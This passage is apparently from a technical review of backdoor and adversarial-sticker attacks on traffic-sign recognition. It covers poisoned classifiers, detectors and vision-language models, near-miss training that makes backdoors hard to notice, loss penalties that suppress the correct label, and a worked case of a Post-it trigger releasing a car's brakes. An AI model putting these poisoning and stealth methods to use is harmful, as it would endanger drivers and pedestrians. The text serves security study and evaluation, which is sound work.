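Yuan and colleagues assume an attacker who controls the whole training process. They tested two sign detectors and two vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, which answer questions about a picture in text. When asked what a sign was and what the vehicle should do, the vision-language models were fine-tuned to identify a sign with a glowing heart as a stop sign and advise stopping. On 104 photographs taken from 5 metres, this worked in 96% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the training data. Other versions of the attack made models miss a real sign or identify a blank board as a stop sign, and each worked in at least 94% of cases.

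The attack succeeded much less often once the camera was more than 20 metres away. The signs were 60 cm wide, and for that size the team's formula gives a width of 10 cm for the largest heart that fits on any common sign shape. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, the heart would be 40 pixels wide in the image at 5 metres and 10 pixels wide at 20 metres. A Post-it note at 50 metres would appear less than a third as wide as the heart at 20 metres.

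Yuan and colleagues argue that the loss at long range hardly matters because a car decides only when it is close enough to recognise the sign, but a system like Edge-TSR can lock a label early. If correct readings over the first 30 metres lock in the right label, the trigger has to overturn it in the last 20.

Ambient light is a bigger obstacle for ink than for a sticker, because the ink's glow has to be visible against it. The main tests used 1,000 lux, which is dim for outdoors by day. At 3,000 lux, success fell to between 84% and 90% for the three models tested, and full daylight is often above 10,000 lux. Yet the same paper reports 91% to 96% success in sunny weather, which is hard to reconcile with the lux figures unless the team took those pictures in shade or late in the day.

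In *FRBAT*, Wu and colleagues found a much shorter range by day. They photographed a sign from 1 to 4 metres away and up to 25 degrees to either side. At 1 and 2 metres, the attack worked at least 90% of the time, day or night. By day, the patch was no longer clearly visible at 3 metres. At night, the attack still worked at 4 metres, but only 50% to 100% of the time, depending on the angle. With the lens assumed above, a 60 cm sign still spans 300 pixels at 4 metres, so the attack lacked ultraviolet light, not pixels. Because the lamp's beam spreads out, each part of the sign may receive only about a sixteenth as much light at four times the distance.

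*FRBAT* also tests digitally how large a faint patch must be. A patch covering 1% of the image, drawn at 20% opacity, worked on 53% of GTSRB images and on under 6% of Belgian ones. When it covered 5% of the image, it worked on about 95% of both. A Post-it note covers 1% of a 750 mm sign. A fresh yellow note is far more opaque than the test patch, but a bleached one might not be.

### How much a thousand photographs prove

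| Study | Trigger | Real signs | Photographs | Camera distance | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Chipped paint | 10 | 1,000 | Not stated | 91.5–93.5 |
| Wu and colleagues, rotation | Tilt, stop signs only | 1 | 30 per angle | Not stated | 52.2–94.4 |
| Xu and colleagues | Laser spot | Number not stated, up to 32 types | 676 | 5–30 m | 90.5–95.3 |
| Yuan and colleagues | Red ink | Number not stated | 104 | 5 m | 94.2–100 |
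| Wu and colleagues, *FRBAT* | Green ink | Number not stated | Not stated | 1–4 m | 50–100 where visible |

Even if a trigger works in all 30 photographs of a small test, its true failure rate could be nearly 10%. A trigger that fails 10% of the time has a $0.9^{30}$, or about 4%, chance of working in 30 independent photographs in a row.

The photographs are also not independent. Thirty pictures of one stop sign share the same background and probably the same weather. The published percentages in the rotation study are all multiples of 1/90, so the team probably ran the same 30 pictures through three trained networks, which would give 90 results from only one sign. Xu and colleagues took two to five pictures for each arrangement of laser and camera, so their 676 photographs represent perhaps 140 to 340 arrangements.

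If the 1,000 photographs of chipped paint were independent, the 93.5% would be accurate to within about 1.5 points. But they show only ten signs, and the paper gives no results for each one. If the team took 100 pictures of each sign, all 65 failures could have come from one sign with badly imitated chips. The other nine would then fool the network in every frame, while the network would often read the tenth correctly. Alternatively, the attack could have failed six or seven times on each sign, in which case a system that votes over several frames would probably misread all ten.

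In the extreme case, all the photographs of a sign succeed or fail together, so the 1,000 photographs of ten signs amount to ten trials. Ten successes out of ten would still be compatible with a failure rate of 26%, since $0.74^{10}$ is about 5%.

Photographing 200 signs five times each would be more informative than photographing ten signs 100 times, and so would publishing the result for every sign. Each sign also needs a picture without the trigger, and a network without the backdoor should classify both pictures. Of these five studies, only the laser study reports how often such a network gave the attacker's label to the physical test photographs. *FRBAT* provides a partial substitute, since its team filmed the same inked sign with the lamp off and the network classified it correctly. All the rates in the table come from still photographs, so they can't replace drive-by video.

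### Marks that set off the backdoor by accident

If a backdoor still works when the light and angle change, unintended marks may also activate it. Chipped paint is a good test of this because real signs often lose paint. Jiang and colleagues drew random chips on GTSRB images. A network trained only on clean signs and signs with the chosen chips gave the attacker's label to 87.68% of the randomly chipped images.

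This happened because all the chipped signs in the training set had the attacker's label. A network that responded to any white damage therefore fitted the data as well as one that responded only to the intended chips.

To remedy this, the team also trained the network on near misses, which are images with random chips and the correct label. These made up 5% of the images, as did those with the chosen chips and the wrong label. A network that responds to any damage gets all the near misses wrong, which increases the loss, so training pushes it to distinguish the chosen chips from random ones.

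| Trigger and data | Random version sets it off, without near misses (%) | Random version sets it off, with near misses (%) | Chosen trigger works, with near misses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, GTSRB | 87.68 | 0.05 | 99.70 |
| Chips, TSRD | 80.54 | 0.01 | 96.32 |
| Camera filter, GTSRB | 82.21 | 0.07 | 98.43 |
| Camera filter, TSRD | 75.65 | 0.02 | 98.78 |

The camera filter, a second trigger from the same paper, is a tinted lens that the attacker puts over the car's camera. Near-miss training raised clean accuracy by one or two points in all four cases and lowered the success of the chosen trigger by at most 1.5 points.

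Near misses would make the backdoor much harder to notice. If one sign in 20 had chipped paint, the car would misread about one in 25 of all signs without near misses, and someone would soon notice. With them, it would misread about one in 40,000. A tester who scratched a few signs at random would also be unlikely to find the backdoor.

Some triggers may need this training less. Xu and colleagues did not use it, and their red-spot network still responded to only 5% of green spots, which had the same shape, so colour alone was enough to separate them. Random chips and chosen chips are much harder to tell apart because both are white and on the edge of the sign.

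When the trigger is a tilted sign, the risk of accidental activation depends on the angle. A network that Wu and colleagues trained on a 90-degree tilt responded at least half the time to tilts of 75 to 110 degrees, and few signs lean that far by accident. One trained on a 15-degree tilt responded most strongly at about 20 degrees, which a sign might reach if a lorry backed into its post.

The near-miss figures come only from drawn chips. Jiang and colleagues put the chosen chips on ten real signs but did not test random chips on any. They also don't say how much the random chips differed from the chosen ones, which matters because a real sign could lose paint in nearly the chosen pattern.

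## Backdoors in systems that must also find the sign

The physical tests with paint chips, tilted signs and laser spots mostly targeted classifiers, which give each cropped sign one name. A sign detector instead returns a list of boxes, each with a class name and a confidence score. Several boxes can refer to the same sign, so a backdoor that changes the name on only some of them leaves the correct name on the list.

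### Two names for one sign

A detector predicts hundreds or thousands of overlapping boxes for each image, and several usually land on the same sign. Many detectors then run a clean-up step called non-maximum suppression, which keeps the most confident box and deletes others that overlap it heavily. This step usually compares only boxes of the same class, so two boxes in the same place can both remain if one is labelled "stop" and the other "110 km/h".

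*BadDet* (2022) defined the main backdoor attacks on detectors. In a misclassification attack, the detector still finds the triggered sign but reports it as the target class. To train this, the attacker draws the trigger on a sign in a road scene and changes the sign's class label but not its box. In a disappearance attack, the detector doesn't report the triggered sign. The attacker trains this by deleting the sign's box from the labels. *BadDet* also covers triggers that change the reported class of every object in the scene and triggers that make the detector report an object that isn't there, such as a person on a motorway, which could make a self-driving car brake.

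To score an attack, an experimenter has to decide when a predicted box matches a sign. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The usual threshold for a match is 0.5, which is the IoU of two boxes of the same size and shape when one is shifted sideways by a third of its width.

For a misclassification attack, the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered signs for which the detector reports the target class in a matching box. The detector may also report the correct class for the same sign, which ASR doesn't measure. *BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) therefore added the true detection rate (TDR), the share of triggered signs that the detector still reports under their correct class. A successful attack needs a high ASR and a low TDR.

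Suppose a tester puts a blue square on ten stop signs, and the target class is a 110 km/h limit. The detector draws a "110 km/h" box on nine of the signs and a "stop" box on eight, so the ASR is 90% and the TDR is 80%. At least seven signs must have both boxes, and at most two can have only the "110 km/h" box.

For a disappearance attack, the ASR is the share of triggered signs that the detector does not report under their correct class. This includes signs that it reports as another class and signs that it would have missed even without the trigger.

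Earlier work often judged disappearance by mean average precision (mAP), a score that combines missed objects, false alarms and badly placed boxes over all classes. *Untargeted Backdoor Attack against Object Detection* (2022), whose test images included people and stop signs, proposed an attack that shrinks the labelled boxes of triggered objects to zero size. Dunnett and colleagues reran it on COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes. With triggers on the objects, the detector Faster R-CNN had an mAP of 3.75, compared with 37.0 for a detector without the backdoor on clean images. Yet only 44% of the objects disappeared. The attack also produced duplicate detections and stray boxes, which lower mAP without hiding any objects.

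### Real signs filmed from a moving car

Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Credibility of Backdoor Attacks Against Object Detectors*, tested whether these attacks work outside image files. They released their 44 test videos, with more than 32,000 frames in total, as a dataset called DriveByFlyBy. For the sign videos, they mounted a phone on a car's dashboard and drove past roadside signs at 30 to 80 km/h, filming from 60 metres away down to 10. Some signs were in direct sun and others in the shade of trees. The main trigger was a blue Post-it note, placed at the top of the sign, at the bottom, in both places or outside the sign. Other videos show a flower sticker or no trigger. For a second task, they used a drone at a height of 20 metres to film moving cars with stickers on top.

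This is much closer to driving than a set of still photographs. The car covers those 50 metres in about two to six seconds, and the note's size in the image changes constantly. The phone recorded frames 3,840 pixels wide. If its focal length was about 2,800 pixels, typical for a phone's main camera at that resolution, a 76 mm note would be 21 pixels wide at 10 metres and between 3 and 4 at 60 metres. Detectors often shrink the frame before they process it. The standard PyTorch versions of two common detectors limit the frame's longer side to 1,333 pixels by default, which would make the note about 7 pixels wide at 10 metres and 1 pixel wide at 60.

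Doan and colleagues found that the usual method, pasting triggers into training images with software, did not produce effective attacks on detectors in the real world, although it works on classifiers. The classifiers of Reif, Jiang and their colleagues had responded to real marks after training only on digitally drawn ones. *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023) had already reported that existing attacks on detectors worked only digitally, and proposed a trigger that changes size with the object to imitate distance.

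Doan and colleagues propose a remedy called MORPHING, which changes how the attacker builds the poisoned scenes. As Dunnett and colleagues describe it, the software divides a training scene into a grid and adds objects with triggers to empty cells, taking them from a separate collection that includes pictures of physical triggers. The detector can then learn from photographed triggers, and one scene can contain several. But the method needs that extra collection and scenes with enough empty space.

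Doan and colleagues call the attack remarkably successful, even when the poisoned images keep their correct labels or contain invisible triggers. In their demonstration videos, a trigger makes the detector report stop, give way, keep left and 80 km/h signs as 110 km/h limits. In other videos, the detector misses triggered signs of several of the same types. Demonstration videos are a poor guide to how often an attack works, because their makers choose which ones to publish. The rerun by Dunnett and colleagues gives some success rates, which make the attack look less effective.

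### A penalty for recognising the sign

Dunnett and colleagues suspected that poisoned labels put too little pressure on the detector to drop the correct name. Their attack, BadDet+, keeps the poisoned labels and also changes the loss function:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{det}} + \lambda \sum_{i,j} \ln\left(1 + e^{\,z_{j,y_i} - \tau}\right)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{det}}$ is the detector's ordinary loss. The sum runs over every pair of a triggered sign $i$ and a predicted box $j$ that overlaps it enough to count. The box's raw score for the sign's correct class $y_i$ is $z_{j,y_i}$, and $\tau$ is the highest such score the attacker accepts. The weight $\lambda$ scales the penalty relative to the ordinary loss.

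A box that scores the correct class 4 points above $\tau$ adds about 4.02 to the sum, while one that scores it 4 points below adds about 0.02. Training therefore lowers the score of every confident "stop" prediction on a triggered stop sign, including those that ordinary training would not have changed. In Faster R-CNN, where predictions depend on how the class scores compare, the penalty uses the correct class's lead over the other classes instead of its raw score.

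The ordinary loss, not the penalty, determines what the detector learns to report instead, because the attacker has also changed the labels. If the new label is "110 km/h", training raises the score for that class. If the attacker has deleted the box, training pushes the prediction towards "background", meaning no object. The same penalty formula therefore works for both attacks. Images without a trigger add nothing to the sum, so the penalty doesn't directly affect how the detector learns clean signs. In the misclassification attack with fixed trigger positions, clean mAP started between 55 and 61 and fell by one to about three points.

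For the sign experiments, the team used the Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset (MTSD), a collection of road scenes with marked signs. They grouped the signs into broad classes and removed scenes with signs from the catch-all "other" class. The remaining training set was fairly small. It must have had about 2,500 images, since the paper says elsewhere that 50 images make up about 2% of it.

They first trained a clean detector and then continued training it with half the images poisoned. Each poisoned image had a blue square on one sign. The square was a tenth as wide as the sign's shorter side, with a minimum of 4 pixels and a maximum of 24. A Post-it note is also about a tenth as wide as a 750 mm sign. The team trained separate detectors for squares at the top, at the bottom and in both places, and one more for squares in random positions.

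They tested these detectors on new MTSD scenes with drawn squares and on the Physical Traffic Sign Dataset (PTSD), which has real signs with real blue triggers. PTSD comes from Doan and colleagues and appears to be the sign part of DriveByFlyBy.

### From drawn squares to real ones

The table compares BadDet+ with the older BadDet attack, which only relabels the triggered signs. FCOS and YOLOv5 locate and classify objects in one pass, Faster R-CNN proposes regions and then classifies them, and DINO is based on a transformer. The figures are percentages, averaged over the three fixed positions. The last column is calculated from ASR and TDR as in the ten-sign example.

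| Detector | Attack | ASR, drawn | TDR, drawn | ASR, real | TDR, real | Real signs given only the wrong name, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | BadDet+ | 96.4 | 6.8 | 85.2 | 44.4 | 55.6 |
| FCOS | BadDet | 93.3 | 34.5 | 79.8 | 81.2 | 18.8 |
| Faster R-CNN | BadDet+ | 97.8 | 4.1 | 89.8 | 26.8 | 73.2 |
| Faster R-CNN | BadDet | 95.7 | 85.7 | 94.1 | 99.0 | 1.0 |
| DINO | BadDet+ | 95.7 | 2.0 | 81.5 | 18.5 | 81.5 |
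| DINO | BadDet | 94.1 | 5.8 | 79.8 | 22.2 | 77.8 |
| YOLOv5 | BadDet+ | 92.0 | 7.5 | 67.7 | 30.9 | 67.7 |
| YOLOv5 | BadDet | 96.6 | 3.1 | 82.1 | 21.8 | 78.2 |

BadDet on Faster R-CNN had the highest ASR on real signs, 94.1%, but the detector still reported the true sign, a stop sign, 99.0% of the time. At least 93% of the signs therefore received both labels and at most 1% received only the wrong one, which the ASR alone does not show.

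The same arithmetic suggests that BadDet+ on FCOS weakened more on real signs than its ASR indicates. The ASR fell by only 11 points, from 96.4% to 85.2%, but the share of signs that received the wrong name and lost the right one fell from at least 89.7% with drawn squares to at most 55.6% with real triggers.

ASR and TDR measure whether a matching box exists, not which name has the higher score. This could matter a lot for Faster R-CNN, because the standard PyTorch version keeps any class name with a score above 5% by default. If the experiments used that setting, some of the correct names still detected, and some of the wrong ones, may have scored so low that a car's software would discard them. The setting could therefore inflate both rates. When a car receives two names for a sign, its rule for choosing between them would determine whether the attack succeeds.

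Disappearance attacks lost more of their effect on real signs. The next table compares BadDet+ with a simpler version in which the attacker only deletes the boxes of triggered signs from the labels. It shows the ASR in per cent, again averaged over the fixed positions.

| Detector | BadDet+, drawn | BadDet+, real | Deleted boxes only, drawn | Deleted boxes only, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 93.8 | 59.6 | 59.0 | 14.5 |
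| Faster R-CNN | 94.9 | 62.0 | 4.2 | 0.5 |
| DINO | 97.8 | 85.2 | 94.4 | 70.3 |
| YOLOv5 | 93.0 | 65.6 | 65.1 | 35.5 |

The FCOS detector still correctly reported four in ten of the real signs that the backdoor should have hidden. Some of the others might have been hard to detect anyway, and the tables don't include a detector without a backdoor for comparison. The Faster R-CNN trained with deleted boxes is a reasonable substitute because its backdoor barely worked. It missed only 0.5% of the real signs, so a Faster R-CNN can find them easily, and the 62.0% for BadDet+ must be almost entirely due to the backdoor.

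The trigger's position doesn't explain much of the loss on real signs. The attack worked about as well on them when detectors were trained with squares in random positions as when they were trained for the exact position. With random positions, the disappearance ASR was 62.3% on FCOS, slightly higher than with fixed positions, and 76.8% on DINO, lower than with fixed positions. Size, blur, light and colour remain as likely causes. The drawn squares were all at least 4 pixels in size, but a real note on a distant sign may well be smaller.

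MORPHING behaved differently in the rerun, where its misclassification ASR was higher on real signs than on drawn triggers for all four detectors. It rose from 60.0% to 76.7% on FCOS and from 22.3% to 42.1% on DINO. This fits the claim by Doan and colleagues that their method prepares a detector for physical triggers. But plain BadDet had a higher ASR on the real signs with every detector, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that pasted triggers are ineffective. The TDR resolves this conflict for FCOS and Faster R-CNN, where BadDet rarely removed the correct name, but not for DINO and YOLOv5, where ordinary pasted squares worked on most real signs.

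The rerun is also an imperfect test of MORPHING, because Dunnett and colleagues used their own training data and had to adapt the disappearance version. The adapted version hid only 15.2% of the real signs from FCOS. The original team may have had better results with the setup they designed the method for.

As with the photographs of chipped paint, the number of frames makes these percentages look more precise than they are. DriveByFlyBy has only 44 videos, some of which show cars rather than signs, so one badly lit sign could easily cause a difference of two or three points between attacks.

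### Whether poisoned data is enough

The penalty in BadDet+ requires control of the training program, so an outsourced trainer or the publisher of a pre-trained model could carry out the attack, but someone who only supplies images could not.

Dunnett and colleagues justify this stronger attacker by arguing that poisoned data alone is unreliable for detectors. In an appendix they go further, stating that disappearance attacks are effective only if the attacker manipulates the training itself. Their tables support the first claim better than the second. With DINO, an attacker who only deleted boxes made 94.4% of signs with drawn squares disappear, and 70.3% of signs with real squares. On COCO, again with DINO, the same attack came within a fifth of a point of BadDet+.

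There are two exceptions for misclassification. Adding the penalty to relabelling barely helped on DINO, and on YOLOv5 it made the results worse by all four measures in the table. The authors acknowledge that the best penalty weight for YOLOv5 is zero.

Dunnett and colleagues first point to how training matches predictions to signs. DINO matches each labelled sign to a single prediction, so that prediction receives the whole correction from a poisoned label. FCOS and Faster R-CNN match several overlapping predictions to the same sign, which spreads the correction among them, and some can keep the correct name. Dunnett and colleagues group YOLOv5 with DINO, but its standard training code also matches several predictions to one object. Their other explanation, based on the loss function, is more convincing for YOLOv5. YOLOv5's loss scores each class separately and penalizes even a modest probability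 for the correct name when the label is poisoned. FCOS and DINO use a loss that gives less weight to predictions that are already nearly right, so a small remaining probability for "stop" adds little to the loss.

Disappearance is harder to train because a detector already classifies most of its predictions as background. A few more background labels for triggered signs have little influence among thousands of ordinary ones.

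The choice of detector may matter less to a data supplier than the amount of poison. With squares in random positions, relabelling alone was effective on DINO and YOLOv5 only when more than 50% of the images were poisoned. On FCOS and Faster R-CNN, many signs were still classified correctly even at 100%. In attacks meant to make signs disappear, more poison mostly damaged clean performance. By contrast, Milakovic's classifier learned an almost perfect backdoor from 52 images, or 0.15% of its training set. The comparison is rough because that attack used a fixed trigger position and a single pair of classes. Still, an outsider who contributes a few per cent of a road-scene dataset would probably fail with the methods tested on these detectors.

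A test on people instead of signs found a similar split between detectors. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World* (2025) used T-shirts as triggers to make detectors miss the people wearing them, and filmed about 11,800 frames. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN resisted pure data poisoning better than the one-stage YOLO family, but an attacker who controlled the training could overcome that resistance. In most videos, the attack's success rate was at or near 100%. These physical results may have been so much stronger than those for Post-it notes on signs because a T-shirt covers far more of a person than a Post-it note covers of a sign.

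Developers who run the training themselves can therefore keep the penalty out, but they can't keep out every backdoor. Those who download a finished detector have less protection, and retraining it on 50 or 100 clean images left most of these backdoors working.

### Other colours, and a mug

Dunnett and colleagues chose the blue square because the real signs in PTSD carried blue triggers. They also trained FCOS and DINO with green, red, yellow and multicoloured squares in random positions. The red and yellow squares tested triggers that resemble the signs and are more likely to blend in. Blue had the lowest ASR in every comparison. On FCOS, the yellow square had a misclassification ASR of 97.5% and a TDR of 6.6%, against 93.1% and 17.0% for blue. The disappearance ASR was 96.3% for yellow and 83.7% for blue.

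The main results may therefore understate how well another colour could work, but all the squares were drawn, and nobody in this study filmed a real sign with a yellow note on it. Half the training images were also poisoned, which makes it hard to notice if a colour is only slower to learn. Milakovic's white squares eventually worked almost as well as yellow ones but needed more images.

In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at position and size. They used DETR, an earlier transformer detector that, like DINO, pairs each object with one prediction. In a preliminary test, they trained it with a patch 50 pixels wide in the top left corner of the image. The patch worked 87% of the time at that size, 70% when they doubled its width, and less than 10% when they shrank it to 10 pixels. A sticker looks small from a distance, so a backdoor trained at one size could fail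 for much of a car's approach.

To fix this, they photographed a mug from several sides and pasted it into the training images at varying sizes and positions. They then moved the trigger across each test image in steps of 50 pixels and averaged the success rate over all positions. In the attack that renames all the objects in a scene, a patch trained in one corner had a success rate of 85.2% in that corner but only 4.5% on average. The mug's rates were 84.7% and 82.6%. In the attack that makes objects of one chosen class disappear, the corner patch averaged 9.7% and the mug 99.4%.

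The mug attack is relevant to the dispute over poisoned data because it used the detector's ordinary loss with no added penalty. Its disappearance result counts as a success only if the detector reports none of the chosen objects under their correct class. Together with the DINO results, this result suggests that poisoned data can suppress the correct class in this family of transformer detectors. For targeted misclassification, however, Liu and colleagues count an image as a success if at least one matching box has the target class. Like the older ASR, this score can count an image as a success even if the detector also reports the correct class.

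The share of poisoned training images was again very high, at 30% for misclassification and 70% for disappearance, though Liu and colleagues assume the attacker controls the training anyway. For their main tests, they photographed a real mug and used software to paste it into COCO's everyday scenes. Because the reported success rates come from these edited images, they don't show how well a detector would respond to a real object beside a road.

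## From a misread sign to a driving error

When a backdoored detector misclassifies a stop sign as a 110 km/h limit, it adds one wrong entry to its list of signs. The effect on driving depends on the software that uses the list and on whether a driver is watching the road.

### What a car does with a sign

The simplest driver-assistance systems only show the sign on the dashboard. A driver who has seen the real sign can ignore a wrong symbol, so the main danger is to drivers who rely on the display. Intelligent speed assistance compares the car's speed with the limit it has read, then warns the driver or holds the car back. If it reads a limit that is too high, the driver loses a warning. If the limit it reads is too low, it may slow the car on a fast road, where the traffic behind doesn't expect it. A driverless car has to act on signs with nobody at the wheel to correct it.

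For *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) searched the websites and manuals of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States. They found direct evidence of camera-based sign recognition for 13. For 12 of those 13, they found no mention of any source of sign information other than the camera, although a manual may well omit this. The paper cites Tesla as a maker whose cars try to react to signs automatically.

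A car with a map can check the camera's reading against it. If the map shows a stop sign at a junction and the camera reports a speed limit there, the software can detect the conflict, but it still needs a rule for resolving it. Always trusting the map would mean ignoring temporary signs at roadworks. The map is also an independent check only if its makers didn't use the same backdoored recogniser to compile it.

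Other sensors help more when the camera misses a sign than when it misnames one. The Qualcomm system of Lazar and colleagues uses the strong laser reflection from a sign's coating as evidence that a sign is there. But beyond 100 metres only a handful of laser points land on the sign, far too few to read it. The system missed 0.49% of signs in 221,068 test sequences, a figure that doesn't include signs it detected but misnamed. Its tracker accounts for signs appearing to grow and move faster as the car approaches, which helps it recognise successive views as the same object. If the name of that object changes partway through the approach, there is reason to suspect a misreading.

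The planner, the part of the software that decides how to drive, can apply its own rules and might reject a 110 km/h limit on a residential street. A car that runs a stop sign causes a collision only if someone is crossing and neither that person nor the car's obstacle detection prevents it. A backdoor in the sign recogniser doesn't disable obstacle detection, unless one network does both jobs.

### Four cars on a car-park roof

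Wang and colleagues tested whether published adversarial stickers work on cars that people can buy, and presented the results at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They tested four of these five cars: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. To protect the makers, they don't reveal which four and call the tested cars C1 to C4.

The team chose three methods of hiding a sign from a detector: RP2, from Eykholt and colleagues, and two later methods, SIB and FTE. None of the three had public code, so the team rebuilt them with advice from the original researchers. It also had no access to the cars' own models, so it computed each sticker on two public detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, to see whether the effect would carry over to the cars. This gave six sets of stickers for a stop sign and six for a 25 mph sign.

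The tests took place on the roof of an empty car park on sunny afternoons. For each combination of car and stickers, a driver approached the sign three times at 5 mph, starting from about 50 metres away. An attack counted as a success only if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, which meant before passing a stop sign or when passing a speed limit sign. Without stickers, the cars recognised every sign in every run.

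| Car and sign | Sets of stickers that hid the sign | Car remembers a sign that disappears |
|---|---|---|
| C1, stop | 0 of 6 | No |
| C2, stop | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| C2, 25 mph | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C3, 25 mph | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C4, 25 mph | 0 of 6 | Yes |

Only two of the 30 combinations worked, both on C2's stop sign and in all three runs. The average success rate was therefore 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% reported in the original papers for unfamiliar models. The published rates were also a poor guide to which methods would work. The two successful sets of stickers came from RP2 and SIB, which had published rates of 18.9% and 46.1%. FTE had a published rate of 89.8% and had already fooled an unnamed commercial car, but it failed on all four of these cars.

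Three runs are too few to establish a success rate for any one combination. Three successes in a row are compatible with a true rate below 40%, and three failures with one above 60%. The team estimates that its results apply to at least 33.2% of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is too high because it counts every car sold by all five brands, including the one the team didn't test.

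### A sign once read is kept

The last column of the table comes from a separate experiment. The team parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, and then hid the sign for 20, 40 or 60 seconds. When the driver went past the place where the sign had stood, C2, C3 and C4 behaved every time as if it were still there, while C1 never did.

The car stores a sign's type and position until it has passed that position, however long this takes. Wang and colleagues call this spatial memorization. Ordinary object tracking usually drops a lost object within three seconds.

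This kind of memory makes hiding a sign much harder than making a false one appear. One brief detection is enough for the car to store a sign, so stickers have to hide a stop sign during the whole approach, while a false sign only has to be detected once.

To put numbers on this, suppose the car approaches over a distance $d$ at speed $v$ and has to see a sign for a time $t$ before storing it. The approach then contains $m = d/(vt)$ chances to store a sign. If the attack works on a share $f$ of the frames throughout, the team's formulas reduce to

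$$\text{hiding} = f^{\,m} \qquad\qquad \text{appearing} = 1 - (1-f)^{m}$$

The full version divides the approach into stretches with different values of $f$ and multiplies the results. The table shows the simple version for an approach with five chances.

| Frames in which the attack works (%) | Sign stays hidden (%) | False sign enters the memory (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.1 | 96.9 |
| 80 | 32.8 | 99.97 |
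| 90 | 59.0 | 99.999 |
| 99 | 95.1 | Almost 100 |

The team then measured the three hiding methods again under conditions that favoured the attacker, using the same detectors it had computed the stickers for. RP2 hid a stop sign in every frame between 25 and 30 metres, but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. Its average over all distances was 56.8%, but this fell to 6.6% with the memory taken into account. FTE fell from 47.5% to 5.2% and SIB from 87.1% to 45.1%.

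SIB also has a version that makes a false stop sign appear. Judged frame by frame, the hiding version was about three times as successful as the false-sign version. With the memory included, the false-sign version did better, with a success rate of 87.6% compared with 45.1% for the hiding version. On unfamiliar detectors, the rates were 64.2% and 12.4%.

The formulas assume that each chance to read the sign is independent of the others, which probably makes hiding a sign look harder than it is. If some stickers always work and others never do, an attack that works on 80% of frames hides 80% of signs, not 33%. The measure also counts hiding as a failure if the car reads the stop sign at any point before passing it. At 25 mph, a car needs about 8 metres to stop under full braking on a dry road, so a car that first reads the sign at 5 metres has read it too late, even though the dashboard shows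 it correctly.

I doubt that memory explains much of the 6.67%, because the only car the stickers fooled was C2, which has such a memory. None of the six sets fooled C1, which lacks it. The low rate is probably mainly due to the difficulty of fooling an unknown model. The low speed may also have contributed, because the last 50 metres take 22 seconds at 5 mph but less than four at 30 mph. If the car needs one second to store a sign and the stickers work 90% of the time, the formula gives a 9% chance of hiding the sign at 5 mph and 68% at 30 mph.

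### What this implies for backdoors

These tests used adversarial stickers, and there is no evidence that any of the four cars had a backdoor. Extending the results to backdoors is therefore an inference, and only some of them apply.

The low success rate doesn't carry over to backdoors. The stickers mostly failed because the team had to guess how the cars' models worked. An attacker who plants a backdoor has to guess less because they have influenced the model's training.

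The memory should work the same way, because it comes after the recogniser and stores whatever the recogniser outputs. A backdoor that makes a sign disappear would then have to work throughout the approach. In the drive-by recordings of real signs with blue notes, the BadDet+ disappearance attack succeeded on 59.6% of signs with the FCOS detector and 85.2% with the DINO detector. With four chances to store the sign, these rates would drop to about 13% and 53% if the chances were independent, but wouldn't drop at all if the attack always worked on some signs and never on others. The actual rates are probably somewhere in between.

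A backdoor that makes a stop sign read as a speed limit sign has to produce the false limit only once, but it has to suppress the stop sign throughout the car's approach. A car with this memory could therefore easily store both signs. If its planner obeys both, the car will stop at the line and then accept a limit of 110 km/h for the road ahead.

### One approach to a stop sign

A sign becomes legible before a small sticker on it does, so the car may read the sign correctly at first. Suppose a car drives at 50 km/h towards a 750 mm wide stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it. Its camera has a focal length of 2,000 pixels, as assumed earlier. Suppose also that the recogniser can read the sign from 50 metres, that the note must appear at least 6 pixels wide to trigger the backdoor, and that the car stores a sign after one second.

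| Distance to the sign (m) | Time (s) | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | The sign is 30 pixels wide and the recogniser reads "stop"; the note is only 3 pixels wide |
| 36 | 1.0 | The car stores "stop" |
| 32 | 1.3 | A car that reacts to signs starts to brake gently, at 3 m/s² |
| 25 | 1.8 | The note reaches 6 pixels and the recogniser switches to "110 km/h" |

Wang and colleagues didn't test attacks that cause one sign to be misread as another, but they point out that the result would depend on whether the system is designed to replace the reading in memory with a later one.

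A car that acts on its first reading of a stop sign still stops at the line if the trigger doesn't affect that reading. This design favours the defender when the trigger is small, because a small trigger is weakest at long range.

If a later reading replaces the stored one, the car releases its brakes 25 metres before the sign, while travelling at 44 km/h. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes as hard as a dry road allows will stop almost 3 metres past the sign. An inattentive driver will go straight through, and so will a driverless car unless its map data or planner overrides the new reading.

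A recogniser like Edge-TSR falls between these two designs, because it can replace a locked label, but only on stronger evidence. At 44 km/h, a car covers the last 25 metres in two seconds, which at ten readings a second is enough to fill the recogniser's five-frame vote four times. Whether a real note would meet the confidence requirement is harder to predict. If it produces lower confidence than a drawn one, as the printed triggers of Pasquini and Böhme did, it might win the vote and still not replace the locked label.

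The correct early reading also depends on a clear view. If a bend or a parked lorry hides the sign until the car is 25 metres away, the trigger is already legible in the recogniser's first image of the sign.

### Driving models that answer questions

Some newer systems use a single large network instead of passing a sign's name from one program to the next. The network receives the camera images and answers questions about the scene in words, or predicts what will happen and chooses a path.

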